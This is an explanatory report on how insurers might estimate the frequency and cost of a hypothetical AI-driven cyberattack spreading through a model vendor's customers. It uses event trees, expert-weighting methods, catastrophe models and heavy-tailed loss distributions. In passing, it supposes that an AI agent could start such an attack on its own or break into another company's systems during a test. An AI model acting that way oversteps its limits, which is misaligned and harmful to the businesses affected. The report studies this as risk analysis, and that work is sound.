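Incident databases are better suited to finding precursors than to measuring their frequency. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their incident data and that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. They also want an anonymous, voluntary reporting system modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Mandatory disclosure would bring AI closer to the nuclear industry, where the NRC can assume it hears about most serious faults.

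### Event trees and fault trees

Crane can also estimate the frequency by breaking the attack into steps. An event tree starts with an initiating event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree works backward from one failure to its possible causes.

For Brant, the initiating event is a serious attack that begins through its model, whether a criminal directs it or an agent starts it while doing something else. Suppose this happens twice a year. To spread through Brant's customers, the attack has to get past Brant's monitoring, the customers' own defenses, and an emergency shutdown of the model.

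A short fault tree can supply the first probability. Brant's monitoring fails if the software misses the attack or if staff respond too late. If A and B are independent, the probability that at least one happens is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

With a 5% chance of each, this comes to 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025 = 9.75%, or about 10%.

If the other two safeguards also fail 10% of the time and all three are independent, the probability that they all fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. With two attempts a year, the frequency is 0.2% a year, or one successful attack every 500 years on average.

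That calculation is probably wrong, because the safeguards have weaknesses in common. Some of Brant's customers use security software that runs on Brant's own model, so an attack that the model fails to recognize could get past both Brant and the customer. If neither notices, nobody has a reason to order a shutdown until the damage is obvious. The correct formula uses the probability that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones already have:

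P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given the first) × P(third fails, given the first two)

| Step | Treated as independent | With shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks that begin through Brant's model | 2 a year | 2 a year |
| Brant's monitoring fails | 10% | 10% |
| Customers' defenses then fail | 10% | 25% |
| The shutdown then comes too late | 10% | 20% |
| Attacks that spread through customers | 0.2% a year | 1% a year |

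The dependent version gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1% a year, five times as much. A small shared weakness can account for most of the risk. If each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but 5% of those failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, that cause alone creates a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance that all three fail, five times the 0.1% that Crane calculated for three independent failures. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and Coyne lists them among the features of the NRC's plant models.

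*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conditional formula for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It splits each attack into steps from a standard industry list and estimates the chance that an attacker completes each step after succeeding at the one before. The estimates also depend on how capable the AI is, which captures some of the dependence between steps, since a better model helps with many of them at once. The paper does not use a detailed tree for one typical company's network, because data at that level are scarce and experts would have to supply too many numbers.

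The approach still simplifies a good deal. It treats each step of an attack as either a success or a failure and requires the attacker to succeed at all of them, although real attackers may partly succeed or reuse a method that has already worked.

A tree's main weakness is that it contains only the routes someone thought of. Coyne notes that one reason for the precursor program was concern that an early reactor study had missed accident sequences. For Brant, the tree would miss an attack that enters through a supplier and bypasses Brant's monitoring. Crane could compare each new incident with the tree and add a branch for any that doesn't fit.

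### Scoring experts before using their answers

Both the tree and the precursor calculation need numbers that Crane doesn't have, so it will probably ask experts. The simplest approach is to average their answers, but that gives a badly overconfident expert as much influence as any other.

In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on replacing expert panels with language models, counts such performance weighting among the methods that have become standard in high-stakes fields. The experts answer calibration questions, usually from their own field, whose answers they don't know but the organizer knows or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

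These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. For an expert with accurate probabilities, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares depart from this:

D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

Calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D

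Here p is the expected share for each band, s is the actual share and N is the number of questions. The chi-squared distribution is a standard way to judge whether a gap between expected and actual counts could be due to chance. A score near 1 means that the expert's answers fit the stated probabilities well, while a score near 0 means that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions. All ten true answers fall inside Ana's ranges, five on each side of her middle values. Her D is 0.105 and her calibration score is 0.55. Six answers fall outside Ben's ranges, three below and three above, and the other four fall inside, two on each side of his middle values. His D is 0.751 and his score is 0.002.

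Calibration alone would reward people who give very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score for narrow ones:

Information score = ln(R) + Σ p × ln(p / w), averaged over the questions

R is the width of the full range of plausible answers, and w is the width of each of the expert's four bands. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ana's typical answers of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and Ben's of 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

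Each expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight. Ana's product is 0.125 and Ben's is 0.003, so even without a cutoff, Ana gets about 98% of the weight. If Ana puts the Brant attack at 0.8% a year and Ben puts it at 4%, the weighted estimate is about 0.9%, compared with a simple average of 2.4%.

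Researchers can rarely test such estimates against the events themselves. They can instead cross-validate the weights by setting them with some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration and information.

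That is good evidence that the weights reflect real differences between experts, although it comes from the method's inventor and a colleague. On the questions held back for testing, equal weighting was better calibrated, but performance weighting scored higher on the combined measure because its ranges were much narrower. An insurer that could fail by underestimating a probability might prefer the wider ranges.

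The larger difficulty is finding suitable questions. Crane could ask how many organizations will report a certain kind of breach next quarter, but no calibration question can test how well experts forecast a catastrophic AI attack. An expert who forecasts ordinary breaches very well might be no better than anyone else at forecasting a catastrophic one.

### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

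The most detailed public attempt to put expert figures on AI cyber risk is the one by Murray and colleagues, most of whose lead authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each one multiplies four factors:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

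Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. For the Brant attack, if 10 capable groups each tried 4 times a year with a 1-in-4,000 chance of success per attempt, the result would be 10 × 4 × 1/4,000 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or about a 1% chance each year. If each of the three figures were double its true value, the result would be eight times too high.

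The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help, using past data and a specialist's review. It then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. This lets someone update the estimate when a new model's test results come out, without asking the experts again.

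One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. For this model, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. This is a form of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing what others think. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full set required 50 estimates from each person, so the team used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight models.

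A computer then drew thousands of combinations of figures from the experts' ranges. All the figures in each combination came from one randomly chosen expert, so every expert had equal weight. The team did not use Cooke's scores.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss. It fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. Part of the fall may also be an artifact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data. Replacing a range that has a long upper tail with a narrower one lowers the average even if the middle value stays the same.

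In the one model where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The eight models that rely on simulated experts may therefore understate the risk, unless the nine human experts overstated it.

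The study cannot show which group was right, because nobody scored either one on questions with known answers. The team did check whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as people who recognize they might be wrong arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38, running from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI estimate, apparently without considering that estimate.

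Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but their comparisons are more useful to an insurer. For example, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, so Crane would learn more from better data on how many groups are trying than from another opinion on how often they succeed.

### Turning a long-term chance into a yearly one

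Experts often give a probability with no date attached. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, who gives no time horizon for the estimate. An insurer needs a yearly figure. If the total probability is P over T years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is:

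p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Over an assumed 20 years, a 10% chance becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/20) = 0.5% a year, and a 25% chance becomes 1.4%. The assumed 20 years matter more than Amodei's range:

| Assumed horizon | Yearly chance if the total is 10% | Yearly chance if the total is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 50 years | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 0.3% |

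Raising the probability over the whole horizon from 10% to 25% less than triples the yearly probability, but shortening the horizon from 100 years to 5 raises it about twentyfold. The risk could also be concentrated in a few years, and then no single yearly figure would describe it well.

Crane can't use any of these numbers for Brant, even though several look plausible. Amodei's estimate is for the end of humanity, which could happen in ways that don't involve Brant's customers, and the Brant attack could happen many times without killing anyone.

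### The frequency for the Brant attack

Crane settles on 1% a year, with a range from 0.1% to 5%. The central figure comes from the event tree with shared weaknesses. The precursor calculation gave a similar figure, 1.2%, but this is weak confirmation. Both methods rely on judgments about how often the remaining safeguards would fail, and Crane might well ask the same people for both.

For the low end, Crane assumes one serious attempt a year and three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, which gives an annual probability of 0.1%. For the high end, it assumes one near miss a year with a 1-in-20 chance of becoming the full attack, which gives 5%. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, but Crane cannot say how likely the true probability is to lie between them. Brant's four years without an attack hardly narrow the range, because such a record would occur 81% of the time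 at 5% a year and 99.6% of the time at 0.1%.

The range of estimates matters most to anyone who relies on the 1-in-200 loss. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, Crane's 1-in-200 loss from the Brant policy is zero, because an attack is expected less than once in 200 years. If the chance is 1% or 5%, the 1-in-200 loss is whatever Crane would have to pay after an attack, which could be as much as $500 million.

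## Estimating how much it will cost

At 1% a year, the Brant attack would happen about once a century, but Crane still doesn't know what it would cost and has no losses from past attacks to average. Property insurers once had the same problem with severe hurricanes. The method they adopted has since spread to terrorism and cyberattacks.

### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates thousands of disasters and calculates what an insurer would pay after each one. Its four parts are an event set, intensity, vulnerability and policy terms.

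Suppose an insurer covers a house worth $400,000. The event set, a catalog of simulated storms with a yearly probability for each, includes a hurricane that passes just to the south. The intensity part calculates the wind at the house, say 130 miles an hour. The vulnerability part relates wind speed to damage for each type of building, and here it gives a loss of 25% of the house's value, or $100,000. Under the policy terms, the owner bears the first $8,000 as a deductible and the insurer pays the remaining $92,000.

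The program repeats this for every house the insurer covers, adds up the payments, then moves on to the next storm. A run might cover 10,000 simulated years. The 1-in-200 loss is the amount that losses exceed in only 50 of those years, and the tail average is the average loss in those 50 years.

No insurer has 10,000 years of claims, but meteorologists know a lot about storms beyond what insurers can learn from claims. Weather records include hurricanes that hit empty coastline, and physics limits how strong a storm can get and how quickly it weakens over land. The model can also use the houses that exist today, whereas past claims reflect the houses that existed at the time.

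### Why insurers adopted the models after Hurricane Andrew

Karen Clark's company, later called AIR Worldwide, introduced its first hurricane model in 1987. Five years later, the company had only about 30 clients, according to Clark in Johnson's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). Most insurers at the time estimated their possible hurricane losses from the premiums they collected and did not monitor their exposure, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Premiums are a poor guide to these losses because they don't show how many insured houses stand near the same stretch of coast.

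Recent experience also misled insurers. No major hurricane had hit a heavily populated area for decades, and Hurricane Hugo had cost them only about $4 billion in 1989. A modeler told Insurance & Technology that people had somehow settled on $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost.

Hurricane Andrew hit south Florida on August 24, 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Its clients' reactions ranged from skepticism to outrage, an AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012), but the final insured losses were $15.5 billion. At least 11 insurers became insolvent, and Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites a count of at least 16 failures during 1992 and 1993. The insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims unpaid, totaling $500 million, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007).

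AIR's estimate was about 16% too low, but far closer than $7 billion. However, AIR made it after Andrew had come ashore, when the storm's track and strength were known. Andrew therefore tested the intensity, vulnerability and policy parts of the model well, but it barely tested the probabilities in the event set, because one storm could not show whether to expect losses like that every 20 years or every 100.

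Clark did not think Andrew was especially rare. In November 1992, she wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) that it was far from the "Big One" and should not have surprised insurers. According to Post Online's *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, she later estimated that a storm as strong as Andrew would probably cost more than $200 billion if it went through Miami itself. That is more than Andrew cost in 1992, partly because of inflation and new building and partly because the storm would take a different track.

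### Terrorism and cyberattacks

Modelers can use physics to estimate what a bomb would do to a building, but not to predict which building a terrorist will choose. For that, they usually combine a list of possible targets and weapons with the judgment of security specialists. Some also use game theory, the mathematics of how opponents respond to each other, because terrorists, unlike hurricanes, may switch to another target when one is better guarded.

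A cyberattack has no blast or wind at all. The modeling company CyberCube builds its cyber catastrophes from four components, which Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum describe in *AI Catastrophe Risk*: an attacker, the methods it uses, a technology on which many companies depend, and the effects on those companies. Those components can fill most of the gaps that physics leaves:

| Part of the model | Hurricane | Bomb | Cyberattack |
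|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | Simulated storms | Combinations of target and weapon | Combinations of attacker, method and shared technology |
| Intensity | Wind speed at each address | Blast pressure at each building | Which companies the attack reaches, and for how long |
| Vulnerability | Damage at each wind speed | Damage and injuries at each pressure | Cost per company, given its backups and income |
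| Policy terms | Deductibles and limits | Deductibles, limits and exclusions | Waiting periods, limits and exclusions |

The last row can matter as much as the others. Suppose one of Alder's customers loses $20,000 for every hour its systems are down, and its policy covers lost income after the first 12 hours. A 48-hour outage would cost Alder 36 × $20,000 = $720,000. In a 96-hour outage, the customer would lose $1.68 million after the first 12 hours, but Alder would pay only the policy's $1 million limit.

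Vulnerability is particularly hard to estimate for AI. Laux and colleagues point out that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. A company that uses a model to draft emails would lose little in an outage, while one that uses it to approve payments might have to stop trading. Insurers can ask companies how they use AI, but the answers may be out of date within months.

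### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

An insurer that can't build a full event set can choose a few severe events and estimate the cost of each. Lloyd's of London requires this of its syndicates, the groups of investors that insure risks in its market. The Lloyd's page *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* lists eleven compulsory types of event, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, terrorism and cyber risks. Every syndicate estimates its loss from each, and Lloyd's adds the results to estimate the whole market's loss.

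Syndicates must also create two scenarios of their own to cover large losses that the standard list leaves out. They must report on more specialized events, such as an aviation collision, only if the estimated loss exceeds a threshold. For the cyber part of the exercise, CyberCube has designed scenarios for a power cut, widespread malicious software and a cloud outage, according to CIR Magazine's *CyberCube launches three scenarios for Lloyd's RDS*.

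The results limit how much business a syndicate can take on. Under Lloyd's guidance for 2026, if a syndicate has its own internal model, its estimated loss from a scenario before reinsurance should not exceed 80% of its capital plus expected profit, and its loss after reinsurance should not exceed 30% of that total. If the total is $100 million, the estimated loss could be as high as $80 million, provided reinsurers would pay at least $50 million of it.

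These scenarios show whether a syndicate would survive a particular event. Calculating an expected annual loss or an exceedance curve also requires a probability for each scenario, and a list of eleven events leaves out most of what could go wrong. Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include not only a narrative and a total loss but also estimates of the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 loss and an account of how losses would spread and accumulate.

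### Systemic scenarios and GDP at risk

Some disasters would cause mostly uninsured losses. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published a separate series of scenarios for these, in which they measure the loss as GDP at risk. This is the value of the output an economy would lose because of the disaster, usually added up over five years. If a disaster cut the output of a $30 trillion-a-year economy by 3% in the first year, 2% in the second and 1% in the third, and the economy then recovered fully, GDP at risk would be $0.9 trillion + $0.6 trillion + $0.3 trillion = $1.8 trillion.

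Carrier Management reported on a 2023 scenario in which extreme weather causes food and water shortages around the world. Across three versions of the scenario, the estimated loss over five years ranges from $3 trillion in the mildest to $17.6 trillion in the worst, with a weighted average of $5 trillion. The average is near the bottom of the range because the mildest version gets most of the weight, and different weights would change it greatly.

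The Lloyd's page *Research methodology* describes such scenarios as a way to think about plausible futures and warns against treating them as predictions. The scenarios are also separate from the compulsory exercise, so no syndicate's limits depend on them. People who quote the totals often leave out both points.

### The US Treasury's data calls

The US government runs a larger exercise for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it agreed to share the cost of very large terrorism losses with private insurers. The Treasury has collected data from insurers since 2016 to learn how large those losses might be, and most insurers have had to take part since 2017. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain how the exercise works.

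Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes one detailed scenario. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into several data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malicious software at about the same time. The office gives the exact coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings affected and the cloud service's recovery time, up to 168 hours. Every insurer gets the same scenario, so differences between their estimates should come mainly from their policies and methods.

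The insurers then estimate their total losses and work out whether these exceed their deductible, how much of any excess they would pay, and how much the government would pay. A separate company collects the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. In one scenario modeled for the program, an attack on nuclear power plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already have the staff and software to turn an imagined disaster into a loss estimate, which war games about AI mostly lack. Repeating the exercise would also improve it. Running the whole terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. More than 700 insurers may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the Lloyd's exercise of 2023.

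They accept that AI is a harder case, because a catastrophe could be global and one failure could set off others. But they argue that much of the damage would be familiar. Insurers can estimate the cost of a computer outage at a hospital, whether or not an AI caused the outage.

The exercise is worth trying for that reason, but it would leave some gaps. An insurer with an AI exclusion in every policy could truthfully report no loss from an attack that ruined its customers, so a fall in the total might mean only that insurers had stopped covering the risk. Insurers with silent cover would have to guess how courts would read their policies. The Treasury could reduce the first problem by asking for customers' losses as well as insured ones. It could reduce the second by asking for separate answers with and without disputed cover, though neither change would show how likely the event was.

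### The AI scenarios that modelers have published

Modelers had made a start on AI by late 2026, but mostly by sorting events into types. Laux and colleagues at CyberCube describe six:

| Type of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | A developer trains a model on copied books |
| Output generation failure | A model invents sources for a report |
| Automated decision failure | An agent breaks into another company's systems during a test |
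| AI physical perils | A self-driving car injures a pedestrian |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI to attack hundreds of companies |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A widely used model goes offline or gives corrupted answers |

The framework gives no probability or loss estimate for any of them. An insurer can use it to check which policies might pay, but not to calculate an expected annual loss. Trout and colleagues also say the industry still has to build AI catastrophe scenarios with loss estimates.

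The Brant attack would fit at least two of the six types. It would be adversarial exploitation if a criminal directed it, and an automated decision failure if an agent started it alone. Laux and colleagues say that AI blurs the line between malicious acts and accidents, a distinction many cyber policies depend on. An insurer that estimated each type separately and added up the estimates might count the Brant attack twice.

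### Heavy tails

With no published loss estimates to borrow, Crane could assume a general shape for the losses. For many kinds of disaster, most losses are fairly small and a few are enormous. Statisticians say that such losses have a heavy tail, and they often describe them with a Pareto distribution. If X is the loss in billions of dollars and the smallest loss is $1 billion, then:

P(X > x) = x^(−a)

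The exponent a controls how quickly large losses become rare. When a is 1, a loss above $10 billion has a probability of 10%, a loss above $100 billion 1%, and a loss above $1 trillion 0.1%. When a is 0.7, those probabilities are about 20%, 4% and 0.8%.

If a is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, the average loss is infinite. Anyone who wants an average therefore has to choose a cap, C, and count any larger loss as C. The average is then:

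Mean = 1 + ln(C) when a = 1

Mean = 1 + (C^(1−a) − 1) / (1 − a) for other values of a

| Exponent | Mean with a cap of $100 billion | Mean with a cap of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 1 | $5.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 0.7 | $10.9 billion | $50.5 billion |

The cap hardly affects the average loss when the exponent is 1.5, but when the exponent is 0.7, raising the cap from $100 billion to $10 trillion makes the average more than four times as large. The median loss changes little, from $2 billion with an exponent of 1 to $2.7 billion with an exponent of 0.7, so a series of ordinary losses would look much the same under either of those exponents.

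Crane can't estimate the exponent for AI catastrophes from data, because it has no recorded catastrophes. The standard error of such an estimate is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses, so even ten catastrophes would leave an error of about 0.3, too large to distinguish 0.7 from 1. Crane could fit the curve to thousands of ordinary cyber losses, but it would have to assume that the same pattern holds for losses larger than any seen so far.

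The cap is no easier to set. Trout and colleagues put the health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, including a value for deaths, so a cap of that size is not absurd. Insurers avoid most of this difficulty by writing limits into their policies. Crane's cap is $500 million whatever the exponent is, but a government estimating the harm to society has no such limit.

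### Direct and indirect losses

The choice of cap depends partly on whether the estimate includes indirect losses, which follow from how people and businesses react to the event. Direct losses are what the event itself destroys, such as buildings and lives.

The September 11 attacks caused losses of about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, according to estimates that Trout and colleagues collect. Property accounted for $42 billion and lives for $14 billion. The remaining $94 billion or so was mostly lost output, mainly because fear changed what consumers did. Output also fell because insurers started to exclude terrorism, and some airlines and builders could no longer get the cover that their lenders required.

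The September 11 attacks therefore caused about $2.70 of total loss for every dollar of direct loss. The ratio would be far higher in the AI disaster that Trout and colleagues think possible, where $100 billion of direct damage costs the economy several trillion dollars of output. If "several" means three, that is $30 for each dollar of direct damage. At the September 11 ratio, the total would be about $270 billion.

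They don't show a calculation for the claim, but refer readers to two cyber scenarios that the Cambridge centre helped write in 2014 and 2015, one of them about an attack on the US power grid. Those scenarios are also invented, so they show that somebody has modeled a loss of this kind, but they are not evidence that an AI disaster would cause one. A long power cut also stops production directly, while most businesses could keep working without AI, at least for now.

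The claim could be true. Three trillion dollars is about 2% of what the US economy would produce in five years at $30 trillion a year, and financial crises have cost more. Besides a retreat by insurers and customers, Trout and colleagues think that governments might restrict AI and investors might sell. They estimate spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year, which is somewhat low for 2026. If all that spending stopped for five years and nothing replaced it, the economy would lose $2 trillion of spending.

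An outcome that bad would require an almost complete halt in AI investment, or serious damage to other industries. Some of the money would probably go to other investments, and some of the lost spending would have bought imported equipment, which doesn't count toward US output. It would also be hard to tell how much of the slump the disaster had caused. If investors had already put too much money into AI, as Trout and colleagues worry, the disaster might only bring forward an inevitable fall.

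GDP at risk can't simply be added to direct damage. GDP measures what an economy produces, so a fire that destroys a data center doesn't reduce GDP by the value of the building, and rebuilding increases it. But the owner's lost income might appear in both figures, so a careful estimate has to state which losses each figure includes.

### The cost of the Brant attack

Crane decides to estimate the harm to society first, since what Brant owes will depend on it. It imagines three versions of the attack, which differ in how long the victims take to contain it:

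| Time to contain the attack | Businesses harmed | Average harm per business | Total harm | Probability if the attack happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 5,000 | $200,000 | $1 billion | 70% |
| A week | 25,000 | $400,000 | $10 billion | 25% |
| A month | 100,000 | $1 million | $100 billion | 5% |

The totals include injuries, deaths and these businesses' lost output, but not a slowdown in the wider economy. The probabilities are judgments, and they give an average of $0.7 billion + $2.5 billion + $5 billion = $8.2 billion per attack. This is between the Pareto averages of $5.6 billion and $10.9 billion for the same $100 billion cap, which shows only that Crane's figures are not unusual for a heavy tail.

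At a frequency of 1% a year, the expected annual loss is 1% × $8.2 billion = $82 million. In any year, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 99.7% chance that the loss is at most $1 billion, so the 1-in-200 loss is $1 billion. The worst 0.5% of outcomes comprises a 0.05% chance of losing $100 billion, a 0.25% chance of losing $10 billion and a 0.2% chance of losing $1 billion. The tail average is (0.05 × $100 billion + 0.25 × $10 billion + 0.2 × $1 billion) / 0.5 = $15.4 billion.

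Crane repeats the calculation for the two ends of its frequency range:

| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected annual loss | 1-in-200 loss | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $8.2 million | Zero | $1.64 billion |
| 1% | $82 million | $1 billion | $15.4 billion |
| 5% | $410 million | $10 billion | $55 billion |

The expected annual loss rises in proportion to the frequency. The 1-in-200 loss jumps from zero to $1 billion to $10 billion, so a small change in the estimated frequency could leave it unchanged or multiply it by ten. At a frequency of 0.1%, the tail average is far above the 1-in-200 loss, even though four-fifths of the outcomes it averages involve no attack.

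The $100 billion attack accounts for about 61% of the expected annual loss in every row, and it is the version Crane knows least about. If that attack also caused a slowdown and cost $3 trillion in total, the expected annual loss at 1% would rise almost 19-fold to about $1.5 billion, and the tail average would be about $305 billion. The 1-in-200 loss would still be $1 billion.

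## Testing the estimate before relying on it

Crane estimates that the expected annual loss to society from the Brant attack is $82 million. Nobody has ever seen such an attack, and Crane can't wait for one to test the estimate, but it can look for signs that the estimate is wrong.

| Test | What Crane does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Check the parts | Compares each step of the event tree with records and drills | A safeguard fails much more often than Crane assumed |
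| Compare models | Gives the same policies to modelers who work separately | The results differ and nobody can explain why |
| Vary the assumptions | Changes one figure at a time across its plausible range | A figure with no evidence behind it decides the answer |
| Score the experts | Asks them questions with known answers | Far more than 10% of the answers fall outside their 90% ranges |
| Work backward from ruin | Finds what would have to happen to bankrupt the company | Those conditions look ordinary, or the model can't produce ruin at all |

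Ben, whose ranges missed six true answers out of ten, would fail the expert test. The other tests take more work.

### Checking the parts against data

Crane assumed that two serious attacks a year begin through Brant's model, or eight in the four years that Brant has sold it. If Brant's logs contained 20 such attacks, that assumption would almost certainly be too low, because the chance of 20 or more when the average is eight is below 1 in 1,000.

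Drills can test the safeguards. Suppose Brant's staff stage 200 mock attacks and the monitoring misses 20 of them. They try those 20 on copies of customers' systems, where five get through, and the emergency shutdown comes too late for one of the five. Every result matches Crane's event tree exactly, but the evidence gets thinner at each step:

| Step | Failures | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
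| Brant's monitoring | 20 of 200 | 6% to 15% |
| Customers' defenses, once monitoring has failed | 5 of 20 | 9% to 49% |
| Shutdown, once both have failed | 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% |

Brant could narrow the last interval by staging many more attacks of the kind that beat the first two safeguards. Even then, the drills would cover only attacks its staff could think of.

Xu and colleagues ran similar checks on a method for pricing the damage that AI agents do. Their method uses rules to turn the log of an agent's actions into an estimated loss. Experts reviewed 300 of the estimates and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable. On 5,000 recorded coding tasks, however, the underlying risk score ranked the riskier of two runs higher only about 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On a simulated portfolio, the method cut the average pricing error from $17,700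 to $569, but nobody yet knows how well it would predict real claims.

### Comparing models

Suppose Alder sends its list of policies to two modeling companies. One estimates the 1-in-200 loss at $250 million and the other at $1 billion. Alder would learn more by asking both companies for the loss from one fixed event, such as a 48-hour outage of Brant's model, than by averaging the two estimates. If their answers are close, the companies probably disagree about how often such events happen. If not, they disagree about the damage or about what the policies cover.

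Loss estimates can differ widely even after an event. Industry estimates of the losses from a November 2025 outage at a major technology provider ranged from $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Forecasts of a future outage should differ even more, because forecasters don't know which provider will fail or for how long.

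Models can also give similar results because they all leave out the same thing. Floods in Thailand in 2011 cost insurers roughly $15 billion, but the main commercial catastrophe models did not cover flooding there. Many of the flooded factories supplied car and electronics companies in other countries, and those companies lost production too.

### Varying the assumptions and working backward from ruin

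Crane can change one assumption at a time and see what happens to the $82 million:

| Assumption | Crane's figure | Range tried | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks a year | 2 | 1 to 4 | $41 million to $164 million |
| Brant's monitoring fails | 10% | 5% to 20% | $41 million to $164 million |
| Customers' defenses then fail | 25% | 10% to 50% | $33 million to $164 million |
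| The shutdown then comes too late | 20% | 10% to 50% | $41 million to $205 million |
| Cost of the worst attack | $100 billion | $50 billion to $3 trillion | $57 million to $1.5 billion |

The cost of the worst attack matters far more than anything else in the table, and Crane has almost no evidence for it, so the $82 million estimate fails this test.

Changing one figure at a time also understates the uncertainty. The attack has a 0.05% chance each year if all four frequency assumptions are at their low ends, and a 20% chance if all four are at their high ends. Brant's four years without an attack do little to rule out the high figure, since a 20% yearly chance would produce the same record 41% of the time. A much more capable model could make all four assumptions too low at once.

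Crane works backward from the $20 billion loss that would bankrupt Brant. On Crane's figures, only the $100 billion attack would cost Brant that much, and the chance of that attack is 1% × 5% = 0.05% a year, or once in 2,000 years. But if a court blamed Brant for all the harm, a $20 billion attack would be enough. Such an attack could cost 40,000 businesses an average of $500,000 each, which lies between Crane's one-week and one-month versions of the attack. Brant could therefore go bankrupt if its customers took about two weeks to contain an attack and Brant then lost in court. Both are plausible, so Crane should not rely much on the 1-in-2,000 figure.

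### How the Reactor Safety Study turned out

Nuclear engineers made a similar estimate half a century ago, and there is now some record to compare it with. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated the risk of accidents at US water-cooled reactors. These reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the chance of a melt was below about 1.5% per reactor-year. Using event trees and fault trees, the study put the chance at about 1 in 20,000, 300 times lower than that limit. It gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

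Critics in Congress thought the summary made the results look too certain, and the NRC asked seven experts to review the work. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the panel praised the methods but found that the team had understated its uncertainty and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after equipment failures and operator mistakes. The reactor had lost coolant through a small opening, a type of accident the team had found to be more important than people thought.

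Whether 1 in 20,000 was a good estimate depends on which reactors and accidents one counts:

| What counts | Core-damage accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commercial water-cooled reactors since 1975 | 1 | about 4,500 | 4,500 reactor-years |
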